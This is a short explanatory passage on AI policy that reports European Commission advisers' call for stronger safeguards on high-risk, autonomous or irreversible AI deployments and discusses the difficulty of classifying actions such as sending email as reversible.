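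In a joint statement on 16 November, the European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers concluded that deployments need stronger testing, oversight and safeguards if they are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). Under such a rule, an agent that emails customers could need extra safeguards even if an employee approves each message, because nobody can take back an email that the customer has read.

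A law that used reversibility in this way would have to specify who decides whether an action can be undone. Researchers already disagree about email, which one group classifies as compensable and another as irreversible. A company choosing the label would have a reason to prefer the one with fewer duties.
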